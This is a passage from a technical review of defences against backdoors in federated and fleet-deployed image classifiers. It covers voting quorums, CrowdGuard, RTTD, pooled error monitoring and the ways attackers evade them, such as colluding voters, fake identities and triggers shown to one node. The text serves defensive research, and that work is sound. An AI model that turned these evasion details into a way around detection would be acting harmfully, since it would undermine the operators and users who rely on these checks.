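| 3 | 64.7% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 42.0% | 46.9% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 100% |

Changing the quorum protects against one kind of lie but makes the other more effective. With two liars, a quorum of four raises detection to 94% and false alarms to 19%. A quorum of six lowers detection to 55% and false alarms to 0.5%.

Andreina and colleagues analysed lying voters but did not simulate them. If a share $\rho$ of the honest voters misjudge a bad model, they require the remaining honest voters to outnumber the liars:

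$$(1-\rho)(n-m)>m.$$

In the tests, at most about half the voters misjudged a malicious model. With ten voters and $\rho=0.5$, the condition becomes $m<3.33$, which allows at most three dishonest voters.

This limit is optimistic because it leaves no room for honest voters to raise false alarms. With three liars, the quorum must be at least four, or the liars could reject any model by themselves. If the seven honest voters each recognise a bad model half the time, four or more of them will do so only 50% of the time. If each also flags good models 10% of the time, at least one will flag a given good model 52% of the time, and the three liars can then vote with them to reject it.

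### When honest voters make the same mistake

The table above assumes that honest voters err independently. But they all use the same test, so a backdoor that is hard for one to detect is probably hard for the others.

Suppose each voter flags a backdoor with probability 0.95 for half of all backdoors and 0.45 for the other half. The average is still 0.7, but with ten honest voters and a quorum of five, the detection rate falls from 95% to 75%. If no voter can detect a certain kind of backdoor, adding voters doesn't help.

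False alarms can also coincide. For example, a hospital with rare cases might contribute an unusual but honest update in one round out of ten. Suppose each voter flags the resulting model with probability 0.55 and other good models with probability 0.05. The average false-alarm rate is again 0.1, but the voters would wrongly reject about 7% of good models instead of 0.2%.

In the FEMNIST results, the voters succeeded and failed together. With a history of ten models they missed every attack, and with 20 they caught every attack at any quorum from three to nine. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. In one division of the data, the server had about as many images as an average client and wrongly flagged 13.6% of good models. Ten independent voters with that false-alarm rate would wrongly reject 0.6% of good models, but the clients rejected 2.9%. Shared errors could explain the difference, but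 so could a higher false-alarm rate among clients, whose data were uneven. Ten independent voters with a 20% false-alarm rate would wrongly reject 3.3%.

Differences in the voters' data help only if enough voters have the data needed to find a particular backdoor. A network could also give voters different tests, so that a weakness in one test does not affect every voter.

### Fake identities

A quorum limits how many voters an attacker can control, but the limit gives little protection if anyone can register unlimited clients. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks ten voters at random. The chance that at least five are malicious is about 0.15%. If the attacker registers 500 fake clients, 600 of the 1,500 are malicious and the chance rises to about 37%. With five malicious voters, the attacker can reject any good model and will usually get a bad one accepted.

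Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, consider an attacker who replaces each fake client with a new one after a single attack. Banning clients after they attack doesn't stop this attacker, and a reputation score can't be based on past behaviour because every malicious client is new.

The network therefore has to make identities hard to obtain or verify them outside the training process. A group of hospitals can check who its members are. An app that anyone can install needs some other limit on registration, such as one vote per verified device, but an attacker with many real devices can still cast many votes.

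### Testing each client's model separately

Even if clients vote honestly and accurately on the combined model, they can only accept or discard the whole round. If 5% of clients are malicious and ten contribute to each round, 40% of rounds include at least one attacker. The vote doesn't identify the attackers, so they can try again. Kabir and colleagues point out that attackers can block training altogether this way.

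*CrowdGuard*, by Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), has clients test each model from the round before the server combines them, so the server can remove the bad models and keep the rest. Because individual models can reveal private data, the tests run in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. Before sending a model, the server checks that the receiving enclave is genuine and runs the agreed program. Clients check the server's enclave in the same way.

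*CrowdGuard* also measures more than errors. A model can give the same answer on a clean image while its internal calculations change, so each client compares the outputs of every layer. Let $d_{m,l}(x)$ be the distance between the output of layer $l$ for image $x$ in client $m$'s model and in the shared model from before the round. The testing client $j$ divides this by the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean:

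$$r=\frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{j,l}(x)},\qquad \text{score}=\mathrm{sgn}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2.$$

Squaring exaggerates large differences. A ratio of 1.1 gives a score of 0.01, while a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.25. The client averages the scores over the images of each class. It does this for two kinds of distance, one that measures changes in direction and one that also reflects changes in size.

The client then looks for groups of unusual models.

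1. It reduces the scores to one number per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models.
2. It compares the numbers above the median with those below. If all the models are clean, the two sides should look alike.
3. If statistical tests find a difference or an outlier, it divides the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as suspicious.
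4. It repeats the process on the remaining models until the tests find nothing, or until it has marked almost half of all the models.

Repeating the test helps when attackers plant different backdoors in the same round, since their models may not form one cluster. The method assumes most of the models come from honest clients.

### Filtering manipulated votes

An enclave cannot guarantee an honest vote, because its owner can give it false data to test on. In *CrowdGuard*, each client sends the server a list of verdicts, one for every model. The server clusters the lists into two groups and keeps the larger, which should contain the honest voters. It then adopts the most common list in that group.

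A simple majority vote can miss bad models when nearly half the clients are malicious. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and accept every model. If one of the 11 honest clients fails to detect a bad model, only ten vote to reject it, which is not a majority. In this scenario, a majority vote caught 88.9% of the bad models and *CrowdGuard* caught all of them. With two mistakes by honest clients, the majority vote caught 77.8% and *CrowdGuard* still caught all of them.

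The filter looks for identical lists of verdicts, so it works only if many honest clients agree on every one. Each client judges the 19 models other than its own. If each verdict had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, only about 14% of honest lists would be completely correct, and the filter might have no clear winner to choose.

Honest clients rarely misjudged models in the experiments. Rieger and colleagues report that *CrowdGuard* correctly classified every model as malicious or honest in almost all their tests. These included tests with patches, semantic triggers, two backdoors at once, clients with images from only one class, and a network of 100 clients with 49 attackers. In the standard CIFAR-10 setting, with nine attackers among 20 clients, *CrowdGuard* reduced the ASR from 80% to 0%. Clean accuracy was 62.0%, the same as without an attack.

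Rieger and colleagues also tested *CrowdGuard* against attackers who trained their models to stay close to the shared model or to imitate the layer outputs of an honest one. It detected them all. They argue that such attackers cannot match an honest model's outputs on other clients' data, and that a model that imitates an honest one too closely no longer plants an effective backdoor.

Detection failed only in the first round, when the model's weights were still random. According to the paper's text, clients accepted every model in that round, but its results table implies that they rejected every one. The attack success rate stayed at zero either way, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

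Testing 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds on average in an enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. This delay is manageable for a few hospitals with powerful machines and a small image network. Testing on phones or with much larger models would take more time and memory. If only some clients had enclaves, the server would have to choose voters from those clients and could no longer be sure that most voters were honest.

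### How the designs have fared since

Rieger and colleagues ran the main later test of *BaFFLe*. After 30 clean rounds to build up a history, they attacked a CIFAR-10 model with updates trained to look normal. The attack success rate reached 80%, the same as with no defence in their main comparison, while *CrowdGuard* kept it at zero. They attribute *BaFFLe*'s failure to its checking only the model's final answers, which an attacker tries hardest to keep normal.

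This result shows that *BaFFLe* can fail completely, but it comes from the developers of a competing method. They also started from a model trained for only about 100 rounds, whereas *BaFFLe*'s main tests began after 10,000. Every ASR in their comparison of defences is 0%, 80% or 100%, which suggests that they used very few triggered test images.

*CrowdGuard*'s perfect scores also need independent confirmation, because they come from its own developers and are weak evidence of how it would do against a new attacker. Two recent benchmarks, by Bouchiha and colleagues and in *BackFed* (2025), concentrate on other defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 methods, and found that effectiveness varied substantially with the test setting. *Hammer and Anvil* broke most of the seven defences it tested with one or two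 malicious clients out of 20, once the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked.

### Reputation without a server

Without a server, each node can judge its neighbours by their past behaviour. Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), combine reputation with a node's own performance. They name backdoors as a threat but do not test any. Their experiments, on handwritten digits, measure accuracy, loss and the share of malicious neighbours detected, but not ASR.

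In this method, a node measures the distance $d_{ij}$ from neighbour $j$'s update to the median of all the updates it received. It then changes the neighbour's reputation $r_{ij}$ to

$$r_{ij}'=0.7\,r_{ij}+0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_i+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\text{Var}_i$ is the variance of the distances and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Neighbours with higher reputations have more weight in the average.

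Colluders can gain good reputations by sending similar updates. To catch them, the node raises an alarm if the updates vary little, most neighbours have high reputations, and the node's own loss is high. It then relies mostly on its own model for ten rounds.

With this full method, the target node detected more than 90% of malicious neighbours, even when all of its neighbours were malicious. Using reputation alone, it detected 42% when two fifths of its neighbours colluded.

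Those figures probably don't carry over to backdoors. The alarm requires high loss on the node's own data, and a successful backdoor leaves that loss low. Colluders who plant a backdoor could therefore submit similar updates and have good reputations without triggering the alarm. *Edge-based Federated Learning to Enhance the Security of IoT* has nodes at the edge of a network vote during training, and it likewise reports its benefit under poisoning as better accuracy.

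### What votes and models reveal

A single vote reveals little about a client's private data, but a dishonest server could learn more by combining several votes. For example, it could send a client one model that fails on cats and another that fails on dogs. If the client rejects only the first, the client probably has many cat images. The server could repeat this with other classes. In *CrowdGuard*, clients check the server's program partly to prevent such fake requests.

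Detailed reports can help the server judge a model but reveal more about the client. In *FLShield*, for example, clients report how each model changes their average loss in every class. A client with no images of a class can't measure the loss for it, so its report may show what data it lacks.

Sending a client's individual update to voters is also risky because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the client's training images from it. *BaFFLe* avoids this by sending out only combined models, but combining does not always hide a client's contribution. If nine of the ten clients in a round collude, they can subtract their own changes from the difference between the old and new models to find the tenth client's update.

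Kabir and colleagues instead send voters blends of several updates. In one version, each blend combines one client's update with those of others, giving more weight to similar updates. In the other, the server clusters the updates and averages each cluster. The server then keeps the updates behind the best-scoring half of the blends. When the researchers tried to reconstruct training images from the blends, they recovered nothing that resembled the originals. But blending can mix honest and malicious updates, which makes a bad update harder to isolate.

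*CrowdGuard*'s enclaves let clients test individual models without seeing them, provided the hardware is secure. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves by observing side effects such as memory use. Rieger and colleagues exclude these attacks from their analysis, noting that known ones leak less than 100 bytes per second, which is too slow to copy a large model. An encryption key is much smaller, however, and stealing one could let an attacker read models as the server sends them.

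## Shared monitoring of models already in use

After training, many nodes may run copies of the same model, like the cars with one road-sign classifier. Comparing the copies' answers for disagreement doesn't detect a backdoor that came with the original model, because every copy has it.

### Why identical copies agree

Suppose 100 cars run the same model $f$ and photograph the same stop sign with a sticker on it. Each car computes $f(x\oplus\tau)=t$, so all 100 classify the sign as a speed limit sign. A vote among them would be unanimous but wrong, and adding more cars would not correct it.

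Comparing copies can still reveal tampering at individual nodes. The nodes can exchange a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. If the hashes differ, a copy is damaged, out of date or altered. This check does not detect a backdoor in the original model, because identical copies have the same hash.

A hash also misses the malicious runtime extension described earlier, which can change a model's outputs without changing its weights. If only one car had such an extension, its output for a triggered image would differ from the other cars' outputs. Sending the same image to several copies of the model would therefore help detect the extension, but someone would first have to come across a triggered image.

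The nodes need information from outside the shared weights to expose a backdoor in the original model. They can compare its answers with those of a model that somebody else trained, or with a trusted reference such as true labels. They can also pool results on different inputs, since a trigger may appear at only some nodes.

### Comparing independently trained models

If a carmaker buys classifiers from two suppliers and only one classifier has the backdoor, the two will disagree about the stop sign with the sticker. But they will also disagree about some ordinary images. If each is wrong on 2% of images and they are never wrong on the same one, they will disagree on 4%, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a backdoor.

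Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, search for a trigger on which two such models differ. A customer gives the same clean data to two providers, and each trains a model. The search adjusts a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but also tries to make the two models' internal values differ as much as possible. It measures their similarity by

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F\,\lVert K_2\rVert_F},$$

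where $K_1$ and $K_2$ record how alike each model's internal values are for every pair of images. A value of 1 means that both models group the images in the same way. In one image network, the value at the deepest layer tested was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

A pattern that separates the models may be an ordinary adversarial alteration rather than a backdoor, so the customer trains both models a little further on clean data. The customer flags a model if the pattern's attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, because clean training should weaken a planted backdoor. In six comparisons, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding the extra training reduced this to zero.

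On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified all 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three attacks. Neural Cleanse had a detection rate of 87.5% for a patch trigger, but only 30% for a faint blended trigger. On a model that answers questions about images, the new method detected 90% to 95% of backdoors, with up to 10% false alarms.

The method is designed to detect backdoors specifically, but it might miss durable ones. One backdoor described earlier kept an ASR above 91% through three stages of clean training, so its test for a 20-point fall would have missed that backdoor. Wang and colleagues also assume that the providers don't know how the customer will test the models. If both providers used the same poisoned data, their models might share a backdoor and respond to the trigger in the same way, as identical copies do.

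An authority could supply the reference instead. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority tests a provider's model against its own pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models. One pool held 90 of each, including models from attackers who had adapted to the test. Nodes with copies of the provider's model would need only one test between them, but they would have to trust the authority.

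### Pooling error counts

Nodes with true labels can look for a rise in errors. Suppose that 100 nodes run copies of one model, and each learns the correct answer for 1,000 of its predictions per day. The model normally gets 2% wrong, so each node expects 20 errors. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of this count is

$$\sqrt{1000\times0.02\times0.98}\approx4.4.$$

Now triggers begin to appear at every node and raise the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. Each node sees three extra errors on average, a rise of 0.7 standard deviations, too small to notice. The pooled count covers 100,000 predictions, with 2,000 expected errors and a standard deviation of 44.3. The 300 extra errors raise the count by 6.8 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

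Pooling instead makes the backdoor harder to detect if only one node meets the trigger. That node's three extra errors still equal 0.7 standard deviations of its own error count, but only 0.07 standard deviations of the pooled count.

| Extra errors per day | Rise at an affected node | Rise in the pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at every node | 0.7 standard deviations | 6.8 standard deviations |
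| 3 at one node | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 30 at one node | 6.8 | 0.7 |

Pooling counts from $n$ nodes strengthens a signal that appears at every node by a factor of $\sqrt n$ relative to the noise, but weakens a signal that appears at only one node by the same factor. An attacker who wants to fool one particular car may show the trigger only to that car, so a fleet should report each node's own count as well as the pooled count.

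Watching many separate counts also produces more false alarms. If each node raises an alarm at 35 errors in a day, 100 normal nodes will produce about one false alarm a week. This threshold would catch the node with 30 extra errors but would usually miss the one with three. That node would have to add up its counts for about 20 days before the expected rise reached three standard deviations. In the pooled count, the same rise would take more than five years to reach that level.

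Counting errors separately for each wrong answer gives a stronger signal, because a backdoor sends its errors to one target output. If the model has ten labels and normal errors spread evenly over them, a node averages two false predictions of each label per day. Three extra errors towards one label then raise that label's count by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for the total error count. But the fleet has to monitor ten times as many counts, so it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms from increasing.

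Separate counts also help against nodes that send false reports. A malicious node could report 300 errors that never happened and raise the pooled count as much as a real attack on the whole fleet would. Separate counts would show that all 300 came from one node.

### Missing labels and ordinary drift

Most nodes don't receive correct labels for 1,000 predictions a day. A car that misreads a sign may get no correction unless the driver intervenes or a map contradicts it. If the nodes in the example had labels for only 5% of those predictions, the pooled rise would drop from 6.8 to 1.5 standard deviations. Labels may also be missing for the inputs that contain the trigger. This can happen, for instance, if people check only low-confidence predictions, because a backdoored model can be very confident in its target output.

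Without knowing the correct labels, the fleet can still count how often the model predicts each label. If ten labels are equally common, 300 extra predictions of one label raise its pooled count by 3.2 standard deviations. But the mix of road signs changes whenever the cars take different roads, so this signal is harder to interpret.

Snow, a new camera or a redesigned sign can also raise a model's error rate without an attack, a change known as drift. If snow raises the error rate from 2% to 2.3% everywhere, the pooled count rises by the same 6.8 standard deviations as with the backdoor.

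The example also assumes that the normal error rate stays at exactly 2%. Suppose instead that it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and that all nodes share this variation because they share the weather. The standard deviation of the pooled count then becomes

$$\sqrt{44.3^2+200^2}\approx205,$$

and 300 extra errors are a rise of only 1.5 standard deviations. Adding more nodes would barely help, since their errors rise and fall together.

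A staged update can remove some of this shared variation. If 50 nodes install a new model while the other 50 keep the old one, snow should affect both groups roughly equally. Suppose only the new model has the backdoor, and it causes the same three extra errors per node. The new group then has 150 more errors than the old group, a difference of 3.4 standard deviations. The comparison fails if the old model has the same backdoor.

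The error count alone can't distinguish a backdoor from drift or ordinary faults, so an unexplained rise is a reason to look at the inputs that the models got wrong. If the pooled mistakes include many stop signs with the same sticker, someone can put that sticker on other signs and measure the ASR directly.

### Finding one faulty classifier among several

When several different models answer the same questions, their disagreements can show which of them is unreliable. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) considers $M$ classifiers that each send a yes-or-no answer to a central node, which takes the majority answer. One classifier's answers are randomly flipped with a fixed probability on the way to the node, so they arrive wrong more often than they should.

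Their simplest detector compares each classifier with the majority of the others over a batch of $N$ inputs. If $y_i(n)$ is 1 when classifier $i$ disagrees with that majority on input $n$, and 0 otherwise, the detector selects

$$\hat\imath=\arg\max_i\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_i(n).$$

Suppose four classifiers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and a fifth of one classifier's answers are then flipped. In a batch of 200 inputs, the formulas give about 55 expected disagreements for the faulty classifier and 29 for each of the others.

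This detector always selects one classifier as faulty, even when they all work. Another version takes into account how often each pair normally agrees and raises an alarm only when the observed pattern of agreement is unlikely enough. Shicht and Cassuto tested the simple detector on four independently trained networks that distinguish odd from even handwritten digits. When flips were frequent enough, blocking the selected network gave almost the same accuracy as blocking the faulty one.

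The method detects errors whatever their cause, but the experiments included no triggers or backdoors. If one of the four classifiers in the example had a backdoor, and two of the 200 inputs carried the trigger, the backdoor would add at most two disagreements. When no classifier is faulty, each averages about 24 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the detector would probably miss the backdoor. If all four were copies of the backdoored model, they would never disagree.

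### Dividing input checks between devices and a server

STRIP can detect a trigger without true labels by blending an input with clean images and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. A small device may be able to run STRIP but lack the computing power to reconstruct the trigger and repair the model. *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDefend, which gives that work to an edge server, a more powerful machine near the devices.

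1. The device runs STRIP on each test input, using 100 clean images, and sets aside any suspicious ones.
2. If it finds any, it sends them to the edge server along with some clean images.
3. The server trains a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learns to convert images of one kind into another, to turn clean images into triggered ones.
4. The server gives these new images their correct labels and retrains the model on them, so that the trigger loses its effect.

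Liu and colleagues ran tests on four image datasets with patch triggers. Retraining lowered the ASR from 100% to between 1.7% and 3.5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The paper reverses the usual meanings of its two error rates. By the paper's definitions, the device wrongly flagged 0.1% to 1.6% of clean inputs and missed up to 1.2% of triggered ones.

CoDefend can detect a backdoor only if the device has inputs with the trigger. In the tests, half of the 1,000 inputs had the trigger. If only one input in 10,000 had it and the false-alarm rate were 1%, a device that checked 100,000 inputs would flag about 1,000 clean inputs and ten triggered ones. A CycleGAN trained on those flagged inputs would have little chance of learning the trigger. Liu and colleagues used 500 triggered images for this step.

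CoDefend divides the work between a device and a server, and the devices share nothing with each other. If a fleet of devices pooled the images they flag, it might collect 500 triggered images sooner, and a patch that recurs on different devices would stand out more. But pooling would also mean sending private images to the server, most of them false alarms.

The method works less well for triggers that affect only one class of input, such as stop signs. Blending a stop sign with other images can remove the features that the backdoor requires, so the prediction changes as it would for a clean input. The method is also too slow to check every frame from a typical video camera, since a desktop computer took about 90 seconds to check 1,000 inputs, or about 11 per second.

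### Repeating parts of the training

A user can also check whether a model came from the intended training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, do this for a customer who rents servers from several cloud providers. Their method, RTTD, checks the model while it is still in training. The customer doesn't need to know the trigger and needs very little computing power.

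One server, the primary, does all the training in short stretches and returns the weights after each one. For some of these stretches, the customer also gives the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other servers. Honest servers should return similar models. They won't be identical, because the order of the data and small differences in hardware introduce randomness.

The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models, based on how they behave. The preferred measure, Zest, hides different parts of some reference images and compares how each model's answers change. If eight of the 16 servers are honest, 28 of the 120 distances are between honest models and should have similar values. The customer finds the tightest group of 28 distances, then tests statistically whether enough of the primary server's distances belong to it.

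In the main test, eight of the 16 servers each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It detected all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server. Even attackers who knew the reference images could not evade detection when models were compared using Zest, although they could when the raw weights were compared.

If a single stretch is enough to plant a backdoor, the chance of checking that stretch equals the share of stretches the customer repeats. In one of the paper's examples, training has 45 stretches, and repeating nine of them gives a 20% chance. With three servers, this adds 40% to the cost of training, and with 16 servers it adds the cost of three more complete trainings. The chance of catching the attacker is higher if the backdoor has to be reinforced repeatedly.

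RTTD's main test needs about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy, whether the total is eight or 22. It also assumes that malicious servers don't collude. If they plant the same backdoor, their models resemble each other and may form the tightest group. In a test with three providers that each did the same job five times, RTTD still identified the one malicious provider, but only because most of the models came from honest providers.

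RTTD detects departures from the agreed training, so it finds many kinds of tampering, including backdoors that barely work. It doesn't detect a backdoor that is already in the starting model. When Jia and colleagues gave the servers a backdoored model to continue training, RTTD correctly cleared the honest servers, since they had done what the customer asked. Similarly, if the customer's data contain poison, the honest servers' models will all learn the same backdoor and will agree with each other.

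### Distributed checks of the weights

In *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, Navarro, Standing and colleagues spread a similar check over many nodes. A blockchain is a record that many machines keep jointly so that nobody can change past entries unnoticed. Whoever submits a model also supplies snapshots taken at regular intervals during training. The network looks for intervals in which the weights changed unusually, and small groups of nodes repeat the training for those intervals and vote on whether the result matches.

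The best of four measures of change simply adds up the changes in all $n$ weights between two snapshots:

$$\Delta w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|w_i^{(2)}-w_i^{(1)}\right|.$$

In the experiments, it flagged every interval with backdoor poison, and 86% of its flags were correct. A measure based only on the direction of the weights flagged 17% of the poisoned intervals. The reported rates for all four measures are consistent with a test of only six poisoned intervals, so they are rough estimates.

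Malicious nodes can lie about the result of retraining an interval. The network classified 85% of models correctly with up to 20% of its nodes malicious. When malicious nodes only approved bad models, accuracy was still 80% with half the nodes malicious. When they also rejected good models, accuracy fell sharply once they made up more than 20% of the network. Each test used 20 models, so a single misclassified model changes accuracy by five percentage points.

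Navarro and colleagues treat any difference between the submitted and the retrained interval as a breach of integrity. But repeating the same training honestly can give different results, as it did in the RTTD experiments, so this rule would need either exactly reproducible training or a tolerance for small differences. The networks Navarro and colleagues tested were also small, and the time to compare snapshots began to rise markedly at around 70,000 weights.

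This system detects tampering with the training history. It doesn't monitor the copies that nodes later run, so a fleet would need a hash or a similar check to confirm that each car still has the approved model.

### Evidence from working fleets

The papers that propose these methods report only laboratory results. The CoDefend tests used a desktop computer as the small device. Jia and colleagues simulated cloud providers with separate machines of their own, and Shicht and Cassuto flipped their classifiers' answers artificially. None of the papers reports a fleet in service that caught a backdoor by sharing error counts or suspicious inputs.

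The pooled error count in the example is also calculated from assumed numbers. Whether it would work in practice depends largely on how much normal error rates vary from day to day and how much of that variation all nodes share. A fleet operator could measure both from past records before relying on an alarm.
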